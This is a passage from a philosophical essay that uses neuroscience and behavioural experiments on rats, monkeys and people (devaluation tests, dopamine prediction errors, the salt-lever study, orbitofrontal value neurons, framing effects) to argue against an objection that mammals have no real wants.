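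So for a while the rats kept starting a sequence that they had become reluctant to finish. Balleine and colleagues explain this by two processes. Actions close to the food respond to learned signals of it, while earlier actions depend on how good the food was when the rat last had it. It seems more natural to say that the rats wanted the sugar and were also put off by it, or that they still wanted it because they expected it to taste as it used to, than to say that they did not want it until they drank again, as would follow if wanting sugar required a single value that governs everything one does to get it. Pober's theory, on which wanting something means expecting it to be rewarding, supports the second description, which also fits Homer before he bites into his chocolate bar.

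### Damage to the brain

Brain damage can remove one kind of control and leave the other. In 2003 Killcross and Coutureau studied rats with damage to one of two neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area failed the devaluation test even after short training, when healthy rats pass it. Those with infralimbic damage still passed after long training, when healthy rats fail.

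Other researchers found a similar division in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Rats need the part nearer the middle for goal-directed pressing and the part nearer the side for habits. People seem to have a comparable arrangement in two parts of the striatum, the putamen and the caudate. *Habits and goals* describes a habit circuit that runs through the putamen, the thalamus and the motor areas, and a circuit for value-based choices that connects the prefrontal cortex with the caudate.

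These results count against the idea that a want only summarises behaviour. A rat with prelimbic damage can still press a lever and find a food disgusting, but its disgust no longer affects its pressing. The damage could remove this effect only if something in the healthy brain linked the food's value to the action. But a region can be necessary for this link without being where the want is located.

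### Looking for habits in people

If most human behaviour were habit, people might be much like Alexander's robot for most of the day. Carden and Wood (2018) quote William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, who estimated that at least 99 per cent of our activity is automatic and habitual. Experimenters have found such habits surprisingly hard to produce. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to create them in people. According to Perez and Dickinson, two of these were attempts to reproduce a well-known 2009 result in which longer training seemed to make people insensitive to devaluation. Four laboratories later ran a joint experiment with a plan registered in advance, and found no overall effect of the amount of training.

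Some earlier evidence for human habits may also have been weaker than it looked. *Kicking the habit* (2018) examined a test in which people's responses had seemed habitual. It found, with other tests, that people knew about the outcomes and could have used this knowledge to decide how to respond. If they did use it, they may have been acting for goals that the original experimenters hadn't noticed.

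These experiments don't show that people lack habits. A few sessions of pressing keys are a poor substitute for years of walking the same route, and participants know they are being tested, so they may be unusually attentive. But the experiments give little support to James's figure or to the claim that people mostly respond without regard to results.

### Habits in the service of goals

Carden and Wood say that habits form as people pursue goals, when they repeat an action in the same setting until the setting brings the action to mind. The goal explains how the habit started, but a person may keep the habit when they no longer have the goal. A man who started smoking to impress his friends may still light a cigarette after every meal, thirty years after he last saw them.

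Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, connect habits more closely with present goals. They argue that an agent chooses a whole sequence of actions to reach a goal, then runs through it without evaluating each step. When Ruth decides to catch her train, for example, she may take her usual turnings without thinking about any of them. If something she passes on the way loses its value, she won't adjust, because she evaluated only the sequence as a whole. They also found that when an action went unrewarded for long enough, habitual behaviour could become goal-directed again, presumably because the sequence broke up into separate actions. On this view, much of what looks like habit without a goal is a low-effort way of carrying out a plan.

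Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks up to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for building work. When he notices his mistake, he heads for another door. Habit explains why he went to the wrong door, but not why he then looked for another. A robot with a fixed route would have stayed at the first door or walked into it. An observer who saw only the mistake might conclude that the professor was following a routine and wanted nothing. Similarly, failing a devaluation test is evidence about only one action in one setting, and the same animal may pass with another action an hour later.

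### From a positive test to a want

A rat that passes both tests meets the requirements of the theory that desire is a disposition to act, at least within the range experimenters have tried. It does what it has learned will produce the food and stops when it no longer values the food, unlike the list-follower who would miss Ruth's rescheduled train. Step 3 may well be true of this rat, since its brain runs a procedure that explains its choice. But that procedure includes a record of what the lever produces and a changeable value for that product, which together function as a belief and a want.

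The rat's behavior could also be described as a long list of rules, one of which happens to cover spoiled pellets, but by Dennett's standard a description in terms of outcomes and values captures the pattern better because it is much shorter. Experimenters choose which lever produces which food, so ten levers and ten foods allow a hundred possible pairings, and the list would need a rule for each one in advance. A rat that learns what each lever produces and how good each food is has only twenty things to learn, and can combine them in cases it has never met.

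The tests do little to settle the disputes between theories of desire. They don't show that the rat feels anything, and Quinn could describe it as another Radio Man, who pursues a result flexibly but sees nothing good in it. The experiments on incentive learning make that comparison less convincing, because the rat's pursuit of sugar depends on how the sugar tasted when it last drank some, while Radio Man's behaviour has no such connection with liking. This gives some support to theories that tie desire to pleasure, provided that the rat feels pleasure or displeasure at the taste.

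A devaluation test takes perhaps half an hour and shows what a rat values that day, not how long such goals last. The test works because experimenters can change that value within a few days. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, argue that goals come first in mental life and that people mostly choose actions because they serve a goal already in force. But they suggest that an active goal probably has a horizon of hours or a few days at most. A more distant aim, such as finishing a degree, would affect behaviour only by giving rise to nearer ones, such as writing a page before lunch.

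O'Reilly and colleagues also think that people weigh costs and benefits carefully when they choose a goal, but that progress matters far more to them once they have started. A woman might hesitate for an hour over whether a film is worth watching and then sit through a bad one to the end. If this is right, how much she values an outcome depends partly on whether she is already pursuing it. She would be strongly goal-directed at every moment, but she would rank outcomes differently before and during the film. This is still a hypothesis, backed by a computer model.

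## Evolution and reward as outside sources of direction

A rat that presses a lever because it values the pellets has a goal in at least one sense, but it never chose to value food. Natural selection gave its ancestors an appetite, a reward signal in its brain trained it to press, and the sight of the lever prompts it to press now. Step 4 of the objection attributes the apparent direction in the rat's choices to sources like these. The objection works only if a want would add nothing to that explanation.

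### Natural selection and the taste for sugar

Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave offspring, but the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that animals don't aim to leave as many as they can. In their view, organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce, and it can keep working the same way where it no longer helps.

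The taste for sugar is a standard example. Sweetness was once a good sign of ripe fruit, and people who liked it got more energy. The same taste now leads people to fizzy drinks that do them no good. Animals will also seek out saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) suggests that saccharin's taste misleads the animal into overestimating how far saccharin will meet a bodily need.

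An essay in Asterisk explains that a reward just for surviving or reproducing would come far too late, since an animal can't learn from having died. Evolution instead produced many intermediate rewards, for things like food, warmth, play and exploration. The essay suggests that beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks.

Tooby and Cosmides's claim excludes one goal, maximising offspring. A woman who takes the contraceptive pill and bakes a cake is not maximising her offspring, but she may well want the cake. Some adaptations are simple reflexes, such as blinking. Others let an animal learn where sweet things are and find a new route to them. An animal using this kind of adaptation is pursuing a goal.

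Saccharin is a problem for step 4. If only natural selection gave a rat's behaviour its direction, the rat should lose interest in sweet water that does nothing for its survival, but it drinks the water anyway. Selection explains why rats have a taste for sweetness, but to predict what a particular rat will do with saccharin, we need to know what it likes now.

### Learning from errors

Selection changes a species over generations, while a reward signal changes one animal within its lifetime. In the standard account, the signal carries the *reward prediction error*, the gap between received and expected reward that trained Schultz's monkeys to press for juice. *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* uses a common version of the learning rule to model how people learn what a cue is worth:

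new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value).

The learning rate *α* sets how far each error moves the value. Suppose a tone starts with a value of 0.5, *α* is 0.2, and a reward worth 1 follows the tone every time. The value rises to 0.6, then 0.68, then about 0.74. The steps get smaller because the reward is less surprising each time.

Many dopamine neurons behave as this rule suggests. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes how their response shifts from the reward to the cue, like the monkeys' learning signal. If the animal expects a reward and none comes, the error is negative and dopamine activity dips.

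Researchers still dispute what these neurons compute. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) reports general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, but much controversy about how the brain calculates them. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes one rival theory, in which an animal learns by searching its memory for possible causes after it gets a reward. The animal compares how strongly it remembers a cue at the time of the reward with how strongly it remembers that cue in general. A tone that comes before every meal would count for little if it also sounded all day.

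The two theories differ on when the dips should appear. The standard theory predicts that dips for missing rewards appear along with the responses to the cue, or even before them. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that the cue responses emerged after about 25 trials without a reward and the dips only after about 107 such trials. This favours the backward-looking theory, although a modified version of the standard one might explain the delay.

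Another experiment seemed to favour the standard theory. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards that did not follow the original cue, which weakens the link between that cue and reward. The link weakened more when no cue preceded the extra rewards than when a different cue did, as expected if animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in response that animals may group together two cues that lead to the same reward, in which case the second cue would help preserve the first cue's link with reward.

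This dispute makes little difference to step 4. On both theories, a signal in the brain changes what the animal will do later. Neither theory implies that the animal is trying to get the signal.

### Where the reward comes from

An animal gets only sensations from its surroundings, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself how good they are. Theories of learning, however, usually treat reward as something the surroundings supply, as a video game gives points to a player. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this mismatch the reward paradox.

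Keramati and Gutkin propose that the reward is a reduction in bodily need. They define an animal's *drive* as the distance between the present state of its body and a set point, and the reward from an outcome as the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before − drive after.

Their general formula covers many bodily quantities at once and has two adjustable exponents. With a single quantity, one choice of exponents makes the drive equal to the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 100, and a meal adds 20 units.

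| Level before the meal | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30² = 900 | 90 | 10² = 100 | +800 |
| 95 | 5² = 25 | 115 | 15² = 225 | −200 |

The same meal is a large reward for a hungry animal and a punishment for one that is nearly full. This model improves on the thermostat by adding learning. An animal can learn to press a lever because of what the food does for its energy level, and it can learn to act before a need arises. For example, alcohol lowers body temperature, and animals that repeatedly get a cue before an alcohol injection learn to warm themselves when the cue appears. If the experimenter then leaves out the alcohol, their temperature rises above normal.

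Keramati and Gutkin also prove that the behaviour that collects the most reward keeps the body closest to its set points, provided that the animal gives less weight to later rewards. Without this discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal at 70 would then collect 900 by going straight to 100, and also 900 by first starving itself down to 40 before rising to 100. If it multiplies rewards one step later by 0.9, the direct path still yields 900, but the detour yields −2,700 + 0.9 × 3,600 = 540.

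The animal has to estimate what food will do for it before digesting it, and Keramati and Gutkin think it uses taste and smell to do this. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow one delivered water instead. Animals that got this water in the mouth soon switched to the yellow key and pecked until they had drunk enough. Animals that got it through a tube into the stomach never switched, although the water would have met their need just as well.

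Bodily need doesn't fully explain eating, since people eat pudding when they are full. To cover this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, independent of need, for especially tasty food. This describes overeating without explaining why it happens. With a bonus of 300, the meal that was worth −200 at level 95 would be worth +100.

Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to human ambitions. They suggest that a school student who decides to become a lawyer creates something like a new set point, and that passing an exam is rewarding because it brings her closer to it. They cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to work until they had earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. But the theory also needs to explain where such set points come from. The student can't have chosen law for its rewards if the rewards consist of progress towards becoming a lawyer. Juechems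 and Summerfield acknowledge this circularity and say they do not know how people set their goals. They mention advertising and the influence of friends, and think the process is at least partly arbitrary.

If reward depends on the animal's own needs and set points, it is not an outside source of direction in the way that a game's points are. The hypothalamus, which tracks many of these needs, is as much a part of the brain as the cortex. Reward may still come from outside the part of the brain that learns, but that would show only that one part of the brain directs another, not that the brain as a whole gets its direction from elsewhere.

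### Why the reward signal need not be the goal

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes that a mostly innate "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem trains a "learning subsystem" that includes the cortex, according to the Asterisk essay's summary of his theory. The learning subsystem builds a picture of the world, with concepts such as "colleague" that genes could not specify in advance. Other circuits learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react when these concepts come to mind, which is how a scientist can feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of someone she admires. According to the essay, the details of the theory are far from validated.

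Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes the learner as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The agent plans, and does whatever it expects will satisfy its desires. The demon only compares how much the agent desired something with how much reward arrived, and adjusts the desire to reduce the difference, without understanding anything about the world. For example, if the agent had 10 points of desire for an outcome that brings −5 points of reward, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

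An agent usually comes to want things in the world that came with reward, rather than the reward signal itself. Suppose Ines learns as a small child that sweets are worth 1, and they keep bringing her a reward of 1. The prediction error is now zero, so her desires stop changing. Years later she reads in a textbook that sweets cause a reward signal in her brain. This gives her another way to predict the same reward, but the error is still zero, so she goes on wanting sweets and doesn't come to want the signal itself.

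Byrnes thinks that almost everyone wants the signal to some extent, in that they want to feel good, but that almost nobody cares only about that. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy draft, describes older cases in which patients who could press a button to stimulate areas deep in their own brains did so almost continually, sometimes to the exclusion of everything else. This shows that brain stimulation can create a powerful urge to press a button, but not that these patients had been seeking such stimulation all along when they ate breakfast or visited their friends.

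Byrnes describes the agent and the demon together as a system that maximises reward. The agent can still have desires of its own, just as a company can maximise profit while its cook wants only to make good soup. Byrnes also expects the demon's crude edits to leave the agent with conflicting desires, so that the same plan appeals to it when it thinks of the plan in one way and repels it when it thinks of the plan in another. If he is right, step 2 of the objection is true of mammals because of how they acquire desires, and the conclusion that they want nothing is false.

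### "Wanting" without liking

The remaining outside source of direction is cues in the present surroundings. A man who was not thinking about food can become hungry when he smells bread. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls this pull *incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks, and argues that it is distinct from liking. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, but produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning about it. This is another challenge to the standard view that dopamine signals a prediction error.

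*Liking versus Wanting* summarises the evidence from brain stimulation. Animals show liking by licking their lips, as human infants do. If researchers stimulate one small region, an animal enjoys its food more by this measure but doesn't eat more of it. If they stimulate a different region, it eats more vigorously and works harder for food but shows no more signs of pleasure. The patients with the button showed the second pattern, reporting a brute urge to press again and little enjoyment.

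The draft also gives an everyday example. Its author plays a few rounds of solitaire as a break from writing and decides to stop after the next one. He then finds himself starting another, although he is bored with the game and expects no pleasure even from winning.

"Wanting" in this sense is narrower than ordinary wanting. A man can want to renew his passport without feeling any pull when he sees the form. Cue-triggered urges do seem to support the objection, since the direction seems to lie in the cue. If the smell of bread controlled the hungry man the way blue controls Alexander's robot, there would be little reason to say he wanted bread.

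### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether past experience fixes how strongly a cue attracts an animal. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the 1998 paper.) The experiment used twelve rats, each with a tube for squirting liquid into its mouth.

1. *Training.* A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and the rat then got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever in the opposite wall announced sugar water, and another lever announced nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.
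2. *Depletion.* After at least 50 pairings of lever and liquid, the rats had injections that imitated a severe shortage of sodium. None of them had ever been in this state before.
3. *Test.* The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed.

When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pushed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Until then, such strong salt had only ever tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so the injections hadn't simply made them more active or more drawn to levers in general.

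A model-free learner can't do this, because its stored value for the salt lever would stay negative until it had tasted salt several times in its new state. Robinson and Berridge therefore conclude that the brain works out the pull afresh from two things: what it has learned about the cue and the present state of the body. They express this in a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, it says that

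pull = learned value + log *κ*,

where *κ* is 1 in the body's usual state and larger in a state of need. If a rat had learned a value of −2 for the salt lever, a *κ* of 55 would raise the lever's pull to about +2, since log *κ* is then about 4.

The formula is incomplete, because adding 4 to every lever's value would have made them all more attractive. The model in *Reward Bases* can avoid this problem by storing separate predictions for different kinds of reward and weighting each kind by the animal's current need. If only the weight on salt changes, only the salt lever becomes more or less attractive.

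Measurements of dopamine are consistent with this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that the taste of salt normally suppressed dopamine neurons in rats, but after sodium depletion it excited them more than sugar had. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) found that rats that had eaten their fill released less dopamine in response to a food cue, even without any new experience of food following that cue.

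The salt experiment separates "wanting" from past learning, but not from liking. More than 80 per cent of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues at the salt lever, as rats do when they taste something nice.

The salt lever experiment also shows that a rat's attraction to a thing can depend on its state even if it has a more basic goal that does not. The rats' response to the lever reversed overnight, but a rat that always worked to keep its sodium near a set point would behave the same way. The experiment doesn't prove that rats have that goal, because they might simply find salty things attractive whenever certain hormones are high. Still, we can't infer that an animal's goals are unstable just because it avoids a thing on Monday and seeks it on Wednesday.

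It was odd that the rats nibbled the lever, because the salt had always arrived whatever they did, and nibbling had never got them any. In this respect they resemble the robot firing at a hologram. Earlier experiments found that rats newly short of salt often did not repeat an action that had previously produced it until they had tasted salt again. A cue can therefore attract an animal to something that does not help it get what it needs. But the rats' attraction to the lever depended on a remembered taste and a present need, and the robot has neither.

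### Whether an outside origin matters

The fact that evolution or reward shaped an agent's direction doesn't show that the agent lacks wants. If nothing with outside causes could belong to an agent, a rat's memories wouldn't belong to it either, since events around the rat caused them. By the same principle, an agent with perfectly consistent preferences would have no wants, because something must have produced those preferences too. Yet Alexander accepts that an AI built to maximise utility would have goals.

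Step 4 therefore depends on its stronger claim, that a present want explains nothing beyond an animal's history and surroundings. The salt experiment shows that this claim overlooks the animal's present state. The rats had the same training and faced the same lever on the day before the injections and the day after, yet they did opposite things. The injections can be counted as part of the rats' history, but they affected behaviour only by changing the rats. A rat that reached the same state through a poor diet would presumably go to the lever too, and anyone who knew its present state could predict this without knowing the cause. History explains behaviour through present states, and some of those states may be wants.

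If an agent loses its direction when an outside source is removed, the direction might not have been the agent's own. Suppose Omar steers a toy car round a room by remote control. The car avoids every chair leg and always ends up at the door, so a visitor might think it was trying to get out. When the battery in Omar's handset dies, the car runs into the nearest chair because Omar had been making all the corrections.

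None of the three sources directs a rat quite as Omar directs the car. Natural selection makes no corrections during an animal's life, and a neutered dog still begs for food even though it can't reproduce. The reward signal does make corrections, but mostly by changing what the animal will do next time. In Adams and Dickinson's test, rats adjusted their lever pressing to the value of the pellets even though they received none during the test. This is only indirect evidence that a rat can pursue a goal without the reward signal, because the test removed the food but not the signal. In Byrnes's account, though, the agent would keep its desires and go on planning if the demon stopped working.

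Cues come closest to being an outside source of direction, since a rat can no longer approach a lever that has been taken away. But a direction can disappear along with its outside source for ordinary reasons. When the rats in the salt experiment had recovered their sodium, the lever partly repelled them again, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water since the test day. Thirst also goes away after a drink, and nobody concludes that the drinker never wanted water. A man who thinks of crisps only when he passes the vending machine may want them only while he can see it. His want depends on the machine, but he is the one who corrects course if he finds that he has no coins and goes to borrow some.

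So the car lacks a direction of its own because Omar steers it from moment to moment, not merely because its direction has an outside cause. This test does not settle every case. Suppose a surgeon secretly gives a man an urge to collect spoons, and the man then finds the shops and saves the money by himself. He makes all his own corrections, yet many people would hesitate to call the want his own. They may hesitate less because of the surgeon than because they are unsure whether the man would endorse the urge if he thought about it. The same doubt can arise about an addict's craving, but it could hardly arise about a rat's appetite for salt, since a rat probably can't endorse or reject that appetite.

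## How consistent and stable preferences are

The rats that avoided the salt lever one day and nibbled it the next may have had the same goal on both days, since only their need for salt had changed. Step 2 of the objection is the stronger claim that mammals' choices fit no consistent, stable ranking of outcomes. Neuroscientists have looked for something in the brain that could produce such a ranking. Psychologists and economists have looked for a ranking in choices, often by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the choice changes.

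### Neurons that track value

If a monkey splits its choices evenly between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth about three drops of apple to it. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, while monkeys made choices like this. Some neurons fired according to the value of a juice on offer, and others according to the value of the juice the monkey chose. Their firing didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so the neurons seemed to track the juices rather than the monkey's movements.

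Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006) describes a common scale that would allow a brain to compare goods, such as apples and oranges, that have no other natural basis for comparison. Researchers call a value on such a scale a *common currency*. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that the same few regions of the human brain respond to the value of money, tastes, smells, faces and landscapes, but questions whether this amounts to a common currency.

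The follow-up *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) tested whether a neuron's response to one good depends on the alternative. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the result with the example of a restaurant menu. The neurons respond to steak the same way whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. If each dish has one fixed value and the diner always chooses the dish with the higher value, she can't have inconsistent preferences such as lobster over steak, steak over salmon, and salmon over lobster.

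Recordings show only that the firing correlates with the choices. To find out whether it affects them, researchers have passed small electric currents through the region. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, summarise earlier experiments in which currents of 25 microamps or more shifted monkeys' choices, apparently by changing how much an offer was worth to them. In the new experiments, they showed monkeys two offers in turn and applied only 5 to 15 microamps during one of them.

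Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, they described the monkeys' choices by

probability of choosing apple = Φ(*η* log(*q*/*ρ*)).

Here *q* is the number of drops of apple on offer for each drop of grape, and *ρ* is the value of *q* at which the monkey is indifferent. *η* measures how reliably the monkey chooses the better offer, and Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. The table uses invented numbers, and *ρ* is 3 throughout.

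| Drops of apple per drop of grape | Chooses apple, no current (*η* = 3) | Chooses apple, with current (*η* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 81% | 67% |

Current during the second offer had this kind of effect, lowering *η* but leaving *ρ* largely unchanged. Current during the first offer didn't lower *η*. Since a monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the weak current disrupted the comparison and not the values. The monkeys were no slower and abandoned no more trials than usual, so they hadn't just lost interest. A monkey in this state has the same relative value for the two juices as before, but more often chooses the offer it values less. Choices can therefore be inconsistent because of noise, even when the underlying ranking is steady.

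Rodent studies conflict on whether choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of this region in rats, having switched off the outer part in an earlier study. Neither changed how the rats chose between goods. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that switching off an outer part of the region in mice made the relative value of two juices change erratically. The mice also reverted to routines, such as always licking on one side. Other parts of the brain carry value signals too, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that interfering with several of them also changes decisions. If mammals have a scale of value, it may not be located in any one part of the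 brain.

### Whether the brain needs a common currency

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that the brain uses values to make most choices. They define a value as a number that an option has independently of the other options, on a single scale for all kinds of goods. They accept that the brain can compute values when it has to.

A neuron whose firing rises with value may be tracking something else that rises with value, such as attention or the vigour of the coming movement. Most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, and some fire less as value increases. Experiments usually involve only a few juices, so if the neurons coded only which juice was which, some would by chance fire most for the best juice and least for the worst.

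Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, based on the idea that amounts of a currency add up. A monkey could learn that two pictures each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice and that a third signals 0.2. When it first sees the two small offers together, its value neurons should respond as they do to the single larger one. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test.

They also argue that an animal can choose well without measuring its options on a common scale. Someone offered an orange or a car will take the orange if she is dying of thirst and the car if she has to get somewhere, and needs no exact value for either. In experiments, people looking for a flat tend to compare one feature at a time across all the options, rather than scoring each flat on everything and comparing the totals. Under one well-known rule, the *priority heuristic*, they compare options on the most important feature,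 stop if the difference is big enough, and otherwise move on to the next feature.

A swarm of bees chooses a home in a similarly piecemeal way. Possible sites differ in about twenty ways, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and badly. She then signals to the others how good the site seemed, and scouts for different sites compete for followers. The signals correlate with the quality of the sites, although no bee has added up a site's merits.

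Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains learn policies directly. In actor-critic learning, one such method, a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, and an "actor" becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the estimate. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It will then always choose the third action, which is one of the best, but its weights don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

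In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), people learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to take the one from the second pair, although the other was clearly worth more. They seem to have learned which option to pick in each pair, not what each option was worth. They might equally have stored how good each option was compared with its partner, which would be a kind of value, but not one on a scale shared by both pairs.

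Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that the actor still depends on a common currency while it is learning, because its weights adjust according to a total of rewards that puts food and safety on one scale. He is right about the method, but his reply supports step 2 less than it might. A reward total can train an animal without being something the animal aims at, as the case of Ines and her sweets showed, and it gives the animal no ranking to consult when it chooses.

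Sripada concedes that a person who follows a heuristic doesn't choose directly by value. But he argues that people still use value to decide which heuristic to follow, since they learn which ones are accurate enough to justify the time and effort. He also asks how a brain could manage its trade-offs without using value. With ten kinds of goods, there are 45 pairs to compare. An animal with a separate rule for each pair would have to revise nine rules whenever one food went bad, while an animal with a single scale would change one number.

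The devaluation tests partly support Sripada's view. Rats pressed the lever less for spoiled pellets before any new reward could have adjusted their learned policy, so they must have used some information about the pellets' current value. But a rat can register that pellets are now unpleasant without valuing them on the same scale as warmth, safety and company. Sripada himself calls the evidence contested.

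Step 2 would remain open whichever side is right. An actor with fixed weights could choose with perfect consistency, and a brain with a common currency could still be inconsistent, as Sripada shows with a hiring example. Candidate A has the better personality and candidate B works harder, and managers choose each about half the time. Then a third candidate applies who closely resembles A. The managers' attention moves between the two qualities. When they focus on hard work, they choose B, and when they focus on personality, they split their choices between A and the similar candidate. So they still choose B about half the time, but they now choose A only about a quarter of the time. The managers added up value throughout, yet the extra candidate changed how often they chose A compared with B.

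### When the alternatives change the code

Some neurons respond differently to the same reward depending on what else is available. Hayden and Niv describe a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. They say most later findings also show a code that depends on the alternatives, and such a code can't show how much an option is worth in itself.

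*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes one form of this dependence. A neuron that tracks the value of an offer adjusts to the range of values available. If apple juice comes in amounts of up to four drops, a two-drop offer might drive the neuron at half its maximum rate. If the range grows to eight drops, the same offer drives it at a quarter. Without a correction, a monkey would then need twice as much apple juice to give up the same amount of grape juice. In the experiments, the monkeys' preferences stayed the same when the range changed, so later stages of the decision must correct for the neurons' adjustment.

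Another proposal, *divisive normalisation*, predicts that the alternatives do affect choice. Researchers first used the idea to explain how the retina adapts to bright and dim light, according to *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice*. In a simple version, the brain divides each option's value by 1 plus the total value of everything on offer. If three snacks are worth 10, 8 and 2, the values of the best two become 10/21 and 8/21, a gap of 2/21, or about 0.095. If a snack worth 7 replaces the one worth 2, the gap shrinks to 2/26, or about 0.077. Neurons are noisy, so a smaller gap should lead to more mistakes in choosing between the best two snacks, even if nobody takes the third.

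Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported this pattern in monkeys and people in 2013. Gluth and colleagues (2020) didn't find it in two preregistered experiments, one of them a direct replication, but Webb, Glimcher and Louie disputed their conclusion. An earlier paper, *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, had failed to reproduce a different experiment on third options by Chau and colleagues, and proposed that a valuable third option attracts attention. People then decide more slowly and sometimes run out of time, but their odds of choosing one of the other two options over the other don't change.

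The dispute continues. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports that data from three sites contain both the effect that normalisation predicts and its opposite, in which a better third option makes people more accurate. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* finds that dividing by the total poorly explains how people value options they have learned about by trial and error. An effect that appears in some data sets and reverses in others is weak support for step 2. Even if the theory is right, normalisation only makes the ranking harder to discern and never puts the snack worth 8 above the snack worth 10.

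### Lives saved and deaths

Changes of wording have much larger effects. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could either save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose the sure option. The other group saw the same options described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the sure option.

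In 2014, the Many Labs project reported that it had repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same effect, at about half the original size.

Muehlhauser based his doubts about wants on findings like this and on the evidence about neurons. He reasoned that if wording decides what people choose, then their choices often aren't decided by a want for a state of the world, such as fewer deaths, even though people seem to have such wants. He added that the senses register changes from a background level and discard the absolute level, which is why a blue shirt looks much the same indoors and in bright sun. Neurons that encode value also encode it relative to a reference point, so he inferred that they don't encode value for objective states of affairs.

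The part about neurons is the weaker half of the argument. Readers replied that discarding the light level helps the eye recognise the shirt. One added that he can care whether he has $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, even though no nerve connects him to the bank's computers. Another counterexample is the monkeys whose neurons adjusted to the range of juice while their preferences stayed the same.

Framing effects are harder to dismiss. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in the original experiment would have answered differently had they read the other version, because no more than 22 per cent could have chosen the sure option under both wordings and no more than 28 per cent the gamble. Some researchers question whether the two wordings describe the same option. David Mandel argued in 2014 that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. He found no framing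 effect when the options specified exact numbers, though others have contested this.

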